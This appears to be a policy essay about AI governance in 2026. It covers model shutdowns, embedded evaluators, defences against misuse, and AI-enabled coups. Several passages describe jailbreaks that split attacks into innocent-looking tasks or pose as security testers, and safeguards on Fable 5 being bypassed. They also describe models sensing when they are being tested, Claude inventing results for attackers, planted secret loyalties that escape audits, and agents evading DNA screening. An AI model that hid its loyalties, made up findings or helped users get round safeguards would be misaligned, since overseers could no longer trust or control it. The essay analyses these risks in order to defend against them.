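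*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text leaves room for later laws. The Paris Call has more members, but its terms are less demanding. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

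### The June shutdown

The United States is the only government known to have forced a frontier model off the market, and it did so without using any of the rules in the table. On June 2, Trump signed an order asking agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the head of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order also specifies that it creates no authority for mandatory licensing.

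Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Since it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains that Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other models could already do the same tasks and that defenders did them routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. A White House official said anonymously that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

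Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic had added filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks and had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations. Anthropic and the government negotiated these terms privately.

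On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it to the public as planned, and said the government had requested this. OpenAI launched the model broadly in July, after the administration approved the release. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved, according to PYMNTS.

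Because of these events, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. He argues this at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the progressive think tank where he works. No single step required a licence, but after the government had punished one company, others had a strong reason to treat its requests as orders. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He worries more about the lack of public rules, which could let a president hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election.

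The description seems fair as an account of how companies now behave, although the system lacks much of what makes licensing useful. An ordinary licence applicant knows the standard and can usually appeal, but this threshold is classified and the administration doesn't plan to publish the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that various officials will conduct the reviews instead of a single office, and that companies not invited to staff briefings remained uninformed. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also places no restrictions on open-weight models after their release, so it would do little about the strongest Chinese ones.

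The legal basis is also in doubt. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a licensing scheme with no plausible basis in statute. The Commerce Department avoided that problem by using export-control powers it already had. But those powers normally target particular uses, such as making a weapon, and the Atlantic Council calls them a poor fit for shutting down a whole service. The Council wants public criteria for restricting a model, and a written finding by officials of broad, ongoing harm before any emergency order. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. These rules would still let the government act quickly but make the power harder to abuse.

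In a survey that closed on June 10, before the shutdown, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030. Experts put it at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The June order doesn't count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models. GPT-5.6 comes closer, but OpenAI followed a request rather than an order.

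Those who expected an early restriction pointed to the EU's new powers, while those who expected a later one thought companies would restrain themselves enough to make government action unnecessary. The summer's events give some support to both views. Officials were more willing to intervene than many had assumed, but a company that expects an order may hold back its model before officials need to issue one.

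### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually had only a short time with a model before its release, and have seen only what its developer chose to show them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

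OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreed scope may limit the groups more than these publication terms, as it did when Wijk and colleagues could not examine the training behind the Hugging Face attack.

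The comparison with bank examiners is apt for access. But a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and their agency can fine it or restrict its business, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. The possibility of publication still gives Anthropic a reason to behave well, especially since it markets itself on safety. Resident staff are also more likely than visitors to notice when practice departs from policy.

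### Where the checks can fail

A test can reveal only the problems it gives a model a chance to show. By a standard statistical rule, a model that passed all of 1,800 tests could still have a true failure rate of about 1 in 600 in similar situations. A million such situations might then produce more than 1,600 failures, and the rule doesn't apply to situations unlike the tests. Testers can also fail to get a model's best performance. In 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public log of policy changes that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer (Anthropic, 2026).

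Models also increasingly recognise tests. Suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict, so it also draws on other evidence, including monitoring during training, records of how its staff use the model, outside tests and research into the model's internal workings. Records of real use are probably the most valuable of these because real use gives the model fewer signs of a test, but they arrive only after people have started relying on the model. Announcing in advance which results would cross a threshold, as thezvi asks, would make it harder for the company to shift its judgement after seeing the results, though it wouldn't improve the tests themselves.

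Most of these checks also come too late to cover a model while only its developer is using it. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, mostly involved an unreleased model. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so it could start using the model before publishing. Its Risk Report describes a review before internal use, but the company conducts that review itself. The US framework covers models that are about to go to outside partners. In Europe, some lawyers argue that a research exemption excludes internal testing from the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

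California has gone furthest here by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The requirement doesn't give officials the power to intervene, which Amodei's proposed law would add.

Companies can also rewrite voluntary promises when they become hard to keep. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause, as *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It therefore now promises to delay only while it has a clear lead over its rivals,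 though it says it might also pause in other cases. Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports and public safety goals, and left existing protections in place. GovAI nevertheless reacted rather negatively at first.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable, and the previous section's arithmetic about several developers partly supports it. But the argument also implies that a company's promise is weakest under intense competition, when it matters most. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them in 2026, so anyone relying on a particular sentence has to check that it is in the current version. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as giving the Trust a say over who reviews Risk Reports.

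One remedy is to make developers' promises legally binding, but California's law shows how a company can limit the effect. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why, and it can keep its most ambitious promises in a separate document. The advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that the weaker document contains nothing binding on internal use. A law could prevent this by setting minimum safeguards as well as requiring companies to follow their own rules, but legislators would have to decide which safeguards are enough while the science is still changing.

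Finally, evaluators depend on developers to choose them, give them access and agree the scope of their work. An evaluator known for harsh reports may find it harder to get the next agreement. Anthropic tries to limit this pressure by barring reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or whose success depends entirely on working with AI developers. Despite its access, METR questioned the methods in Anthropic's Risk Report, though it agreed that the risk was low. But METR now works inside both leading companies, so if it misjudged a danger, both might miss it.

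Lawmakers could require audits instead of leaving the decision to developers. The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The Atlantic Council would instead rely mainly on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already tests frontier models under agreements with developers but lacks money and a confirmed director. Under its plan, the Commerce Department could restrict a model only after the center issued a written finding. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information if officials can use it to shut them down, so it wants the threshold for a review to depend on something the government can establish without their help.

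## Keeping dangerous capabilities from malicious users

Intent alignment gives little protection against criminals, terrorists and hostile states, because a system that obeys its users will also obey malicious ones. Developers therefore train models to refuse some requests. A model that refuses to help build a weapon is following its developer's intentions rather than its user's, so refusal training is an alignment technique as well as a safeguard against misuse. Like other alignment training, it doesn't reliably give a model the motives its developers want.

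Users can also fool a model that has the right motives. In 2025, a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state posed as security firms testing defences and got Claude to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group also divided its attacks into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Better motives would not have helped Claude identify its users, so developers also need defences that don't depend on the model's judgement.

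### Help with biological weapons

Researchers measure how much AI helps people by comparing those who have it with those who have only the internet. They call the difference uplift. This uplift has been much larger for work at a computer than for work in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. About half could use leading models, with safety classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests) switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group got further on average. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than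 without it.

Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but its results make a very large one unlikely for novices using those models.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so the novices were not getting all they could from them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information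 despite the models' safeguards.

These findings are compatible, because knowing a procedure is different from carrying it out. The models in the laboratory trial also made mistakes. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both trials used models that are now more than a year old, and newer models may make fewer such errors. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies, including two from 2024 that found no significant uplift and a later trial that found a 2.53-fold uplift with Claude Opus 4. The designs of these studies differ too much to show how quickly the danger is growing.

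It is also unclear how much uplift among novices would raise the risk of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. Uplift among trained scientists may matter more, since they already have the practical skills and need help only with the hardest parts.

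### Hacking with AI

The evidence on hacking is more direct because AI companies have caught attackers using their models. The 2025 espionage group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

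Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes individuals and criminal groups running similar operations. A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that the most dangerous users are now distinguished by how well they coordinate AI agents rather than by technical skill.

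Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable. It sees only the use of its own models and can't know what the attackers would have achieved without AI. The cases show that AI has made some serious attacks faster and cheaper, but not how much it has increased cybercrime overall. Apart from one case of copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Their stricter safeguards may have worked, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

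### Where defences can act

Some defences change the model, while others control access to it, protect its weights, or make a real-world attack harder to carry out.

| Defence | What it is meant to stop | Cost to legitimate users | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and filters | Direct requests for dangerous help | Refusals of harmless requests | Developers choose the method; EU law requires the largest ones to reduce severe risks |
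| Removing knowledge | Dangerous help even after someone gets past the refusals | A model that knows less useful science | Developers decide |
| Vetting, monitoring and bans | Use of dangerous capabilities by strangers, and repeated abuse | Delay, less privacy, and exclusion of people without the right credentials | Mostly developers; the US government negotiated limits on Mythos 5 |
| Weight security | Theft of a model, which a thief could run without safeguards | Little for users, but slower work for the developer's staff | EU law, for the largest models |
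| DNA synthesis screening | Orders for dangerous genetic material | Checks and delays | A 2024 US framework covered buyers with federal research funding; a 2025 order told officials to revise it |
| Fast software patching | Attacks through known flaws | Interruptions and faulty updates | The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets duties for makers of connected products |

Refusals deter casual misuse better than determined misuse. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the Beam model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in tests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. If each attempt had an independent 11.1% chance of success, someone who tried ten different wordings would succeed at least once about 69% of the time. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but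 the group hid its purpose and divided the work among many sessions. The group later tested a guided rocket, apparently without success.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would limit the harm a user could do by getting past its refusals. Shah and colleagues consider this ideal, but say that nobody has found a technique that works well enough, and that removing the knowledge may do too much damage to beneficial uses. Much of the biology that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous also helps researchers design vaccines.

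### Deciding who gets access

Monitoring lets a developer look for a pattern across many requests and ban the account behind them. In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more harmful. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform also began sending the biology questions Claude would refuse to other companies' more permissive models.

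Another researcher in an unsupported region spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used only its weakest models, which Anthropic thinks gave limited help. The safeguards did not stop the project, but they probably made AI less useful to it. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in these cases meant any harm.

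In two further cases, scientists worked on toxins that might lead to medicines or weapons, and the filters let most of this work through by design. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably tell good intentions from bad in such technical work, so it wants to offer the most powerful biological capabilities only through trusted-user programmes that vet people and their institutions. A vaccine researcher could then ask questions that an unvetted user could not. But these programmes would favour well-known universities over independent researchers, and they offer little protection against a state laboratory with respectable credentials.

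Stolen accounts weaken all these controls. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys, the codes that let software use a paid account, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. American law also punishes some computer intrusions with up to ten years in prison, but this is unlikely to deter people who work for a foreign government or live under its protection.

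### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't get the copy back. Shah and colleagues recommend limiting how many employees can access the weights on their own and having staff work through secure interfaces instead.

There is little public evidence of how well such security works, partly because a successful theft might go unnoticed. Anthropic reports that one criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. This is mildly reassuring, but the criminal was trying to use the model rather than steal its weights, and a government could try much harder.

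A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, largely through fake accounts, and says it has caught seven Chinese developers doing this since February. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping them, but distillation is also a safety concern because a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

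### Defences that work whatever model the attacker has

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This protects against attackers whichever AI model they use, if any, but only if they need to buy DNA and can't find a supplier that doesn't screen.

Screening may need to improve quickly, however. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a benchmark in which every AI agent tested did better than the median human expert at evading synthesis screening. This is a reason to check customers as well as sequences, although the test was computer-based and doesn't show that the agents could produce a weapon.

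In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws and fix them first. But the Russian-speaking espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report also used AI agents to evade detection, having them check whether security products recognised its malicious software and rebuild it if they did. Patching should withstand this tactic better than detection, because disguising malicious software doesn't reopen a fixed flaw. Patches only help, though, if the people who run hospitals, power stations and other vulnerable systems install them.

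### How much legitimate use to give up

Nearly every restriction on misuse also prevents some good uses. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose multiplying two ratios to assess it:

- **Value ratio:** the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use.
- **Targetedness ratio:** the share of harm that a restriction prevents divided by the share of benefit that it destroys.

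If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys.

In Beam's figures, the model refuses 88.9% of harmful requests and 18.5% of harmless ones. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a refusal removes all of a request's harm or benefit. Refusals are then worthwhile only if the average malicious request does more than about 2,100 times as much harm as the average harmless one does good. If the model refused only 1% of harmless requests and still refused 88.9% of harmful ones, the threshold would fall to about 110 times.

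A request that might contribute to a pandemic easily clears both thresholds, while a request for a persuasive email that might be either marketing or fraud probably clears neither. So a strict filter can be sensible for virology but a nuisance for office work. Vetting known researchers and letting them through reduces the number of harmless requests that a filter blocks.

Anderljung and Hazell point out that societies usually deal with crime after it happens, by limiting the damage and punishing those responsible. People can then respond more precisely because they know more about what someone has done and why. Restricting a capability in advance makes more sense if the possible harm is very large, later measures would not be enough, and the restriction can be well targeted. Biological weapons meet the first two conditions, and trusted-user programmes are an attempt to meet the third. But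 restrictions can also keep out academics who would have found a model's faults, and that loss is hard to quantify when weighing a restriction's benefits against its harms.

### Models that anyone can download

Access controls stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, run it privately and train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't monitor its use, ban anyone or withdraw it. Beam is an open-weight model, so its refusal rate applies only to the version that Reflection AI released, and modified versions may refuse less often.

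Open-weight models still have substantial benefits. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and repeat one another's experiments without a company's permission. Users can adapt it to their needs, keep their data private, and avoid depending on a few large companies that could raise prices or cut them off. Defenders benefit too, because a hospital can run a security model on its own computers and a small country can use one without asking a foreign government. For models that add little to what attackers can already do, these benefits seem likely to outweigh the risk.

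Developers often defend a release by saying that similar models are already available. Even if this is true each time, many small increases in capability can add up to a model that nobody would have agreed to publish at the start. A new model should therefore be compared with the latest open one and also pass a fixed test of how much dangerous help it gives.

Hardware limits misuse a little. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, so even compressed to four bits per parameter, it needs about 250 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. Attackers can rent suitable machines, but cloud companies could then check their customers, as Anderljung and Hazell suggest. These checks would not stop a state or a criminal group with its own computers, and smaller models may eventually be as capable.

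### How much time restrictions buy

How long restrictions on closed models can hold back a capability depends on how far behind open models are. Estimates vary with the tests:

- **Hacking:** Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model had reached the level of the best closed ones 6 to 7 months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated 4 to 7 months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
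- **General capability:** Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three.
- **Public and private tests:** *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests that anyone can see, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers of open models may be preparing for the public tests, which would make their models look stronger than they are.

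If these gaps persist, restricting a newly dangerous closed model will keep its abilities from most attackers for between a few months and a year. Distillation could shorten that time. A company could give defenders more time by keeping its strongest model private and letting them use it before anyone else.

A half-year delay before open models gain a dangerous capability helps more in software security than in biology. Software companies could use a restricted model to find and fix many serious flaws before an open model can exploit them. Preparing for a new pathogen takes longer because it may require new vaccines, stockpiles and better ventilation in buildings. In biology, a few months' delay therefore cannot replace DNA synthesis screening or limits on which model weights developers may publish.

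Limits on open weights would have to apply before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. One country's rules would not bind developers elsewhere, and a general ban would block many useful models to stop a few dangerous ones. A narrower rule could require developers to show, before publishing a model, that it gives little help with biological weapons even after experts have tried to remove its safeguards. If researchers learn to remove dangerous knowledge from models reliably, developers could publish a version without it and reserve the full model for vetted scientists.

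## Preventing those who control AGI from using it to take power

Vetting users and guarding model weights help only if the people in charge of these defences are trustworthy. A company's leaders, or a faction in the government that oversees them, might want to use an AGI for their own ends. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem. When a system's principal intends harm, better alignment makes the system more useful for causing it.

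Training a model to refuse malicious users does not protect against misuse by its developer, as in the earlier example of a company that orders a blackout to break an opponent. Better alignment can also remove a deterrent, since a dictator might hesitate to hand policing to an unreliable system whose failures could hurt him too.

Guest and colleagues suggest denying malicious groups licences, large computing clusters and model weights. These measures could keep an outsider from getting a powerful system, but they can't stop someone who already holds the weights or issues the licences. Guest and colleagues also note that restricting access to computing clusters might itself concentrate power.

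### How a small group could take over

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of the danger. It starts from the fact that coup plotters, like established rulers, depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse to obey. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but lawmakers got inside and voted against the decree within hours. The Constitutional Court later credited citizens who resisted, and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

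AI could remove this check in stages. A government might replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or protecting its troops. If those systems obey whoever is at the top, the leader needs fewer and fewer people to agree with him, and eventually none. Even if nobody is planning a coup while this happens, a later leader could use the systems to carry one out.

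Systems might also obey someone other than their official owner. For example, an executive whose company supplies military software could have AI systems trained to secretly serve him while appearing to work normally. Military robots running that software could pass every security test and later take part in a coup. AI systems that help build their successors could pass on this loyalty, and very few people might know about it.

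Finally, a few people might have sole use of the best models. Today a plotter has to recruit strategists, hackers and weapons designers, who might report him. Someone with exclusive access to an AGI could run many copies that do this work without reporting him. These routes also support one another. A president who commands the army may need a developer's help to make the army's new AI systems loyal to him personally, and an executive at a developer may need a president's authority to have the army adopt his company's systems.

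A comment on the forum version of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out, however, that a plotter would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him, and couldn't easily use people to keep them under control. If the systems were secretly misaligned, he would have given them an unusually good chance to take power for themselves. An attempted human takeover could therefore turn into an AI takeover, so preventing such attempts would also help prevent AI takeovers.

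### Would rivals, armies or courts stop it?

Other developers might stop a takeover if their systems were nearly as good as the one used to attempt it. They could expose the plot or help defend the networks it targeted. But if AI automates AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into a much larger one, and a company could hide its lead by not releasing its best model. Rivals are also a weaker check on a head of state, who may be able to put pressure on all of them.

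A coup carried out by robots is unlikely in the next few years because armies adopt new equipment slowly and none can yet replace most of its soldiers with machines. But a plotter may need to replace only the people most likely to refuse orders, such as drone operators or the analysts who decide whom to arrest. An elected leader can also use surveillance and propaganda to weaken courts and elections without robots. Slow automation therefore protects better against a sudden coup than against the gradual capture of a democracy.

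Seizing power is already illegal, but the law needs people to enforce it, and AI might replace them. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. Legislators could require the same of any AI system that a government uses in its army or police. They would have to do so before the government deployed them, because a leader who already controlled obedient systems would have little reason to sign such a law.

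The 25% forecast that two more large democracies would turn authoritarian by 2040 under rapid AI progress comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey. The survey used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. Under rapid progress, the median expert also saw a 5% chance that at least three of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada) would become authoritarian by then.

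Forecasters who gave higher numbers thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. The 25% includes cases in which elected leaders dismantle a democracy by familiar methods, so it is not an estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup. It also excludes cases in which only one country falls, so the chance that at least one of the eight falls must be at least 25%.

### Safeguards against insiders

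Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to set rules that bind even their own leaders. A developer could publish a list of things its models will refuse to do for anyone. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Such refusals add a limited amount of value alignment to a system that otherwise follows instructions, but a model that sometimes refuses its developer could also refuse when the developer is right.

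Such a rule depends on controls over who can change it, because people who can retrain a model can remove its refusals. Developers already run versions without refusals for good reasons, as OpenAI did in the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it. A developer would therefore need to record who uses unrestricted versions and require more than one person to approve sensitive uses.

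Audits could look for hidden loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted such loyalties in small models. Questioning the models mostly failed to reveal the loyalties, but checking the training data revealed them. Auditors should therefore see how a developer trained a model as well as the model itself. An insider who planted a loyalty would have a strong reason to hide or replace the relevant records, so auditors would also need proof that the data they saw was the data the developer used.

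Sharing access would make it harder for one group to have abilities that nobody else can match. A developer could let legislators, courts, several government agencies and outside security researchers use its best models to check what the developer and the executive branch were doing, without giving them the weights. More users would still mean more chances for misuse, so this works best for people whom the developer can vet but doesn't employ.

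Governments could limit their own use of AI by law. They could also buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems could not spread through the whole army. A company's ownership rules can also divide power among its leaders. Anthropic has recently tested both approaches, in a lawsuit and in a stock market listing.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

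American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

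These two uses also matter most for a takeover, since autonomous weapons can replace soldiers and mass surveillance can find opponents. Anthropic's reasons were partly practical. It told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. In an essay that January, Amodei also argued for firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism" within democracies.

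On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

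Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On August 27, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that the company was not a supply chain risk under the law in that case, which requires an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

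On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority decided that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why". The majority also saw the case as a contract dispute, whereas the California court had seen it as retaliation. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now use the designation against any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

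In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

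The case shows how weak a supplier's limits are. Anthropic's terms of use were only a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing how the Pentagon used Claude. Limits built into the model would be stronger, but under the September ruling they could themselves justify excluding the supplier. Because other companies were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic's refusal affected who supplied the AI more than what the Pentagon could do with it.

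Refusing was also expensive for Anthropic, which says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It could afford the loss, as investors reportedly valued it at more than $900 billion after the exclusion, but a smaller company might have given in. The courts did not help quickly either. In April, the Washington court declined to suspend the designation during a military conflict, weighing national security against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If courts defer to the executive most during emergencies, they may be least useful when someone is using an emergency to take power.

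The Pentagon's supporters also have a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that the armed forces can't plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a government, so a company with a veto over the armed forces would also be a danger. This is a good reason for Congress, rather than suppliers, to set the limits. For example, a law against domestic mass surveillance with AI would bind every agency whichever supplier it chose, and "all lawful uses" would then exclude such surveillance.

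### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes how the company divides power among its leaders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven founders hold a special share through a separate company. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. Four founders can therefore outvote every other shareholder on these matters. A different special share gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust its power over most of the board.

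*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, in The Straits Times, quotes the filing as calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and contrasts the arrangement with SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds most of the power himself. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, as the Romanian newspaper Adevărul reported in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, so investors now own part of a company they can't control.

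This protects Anthropic's safety policies from shareholders who would prefer higher profits. It also prevents Dario Amodei from directing the founders' share without three of the others. But the seven have worked together for years, and two of them are siblings. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from the usual stock exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, a seat on that committee. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one devoted to AI safety.

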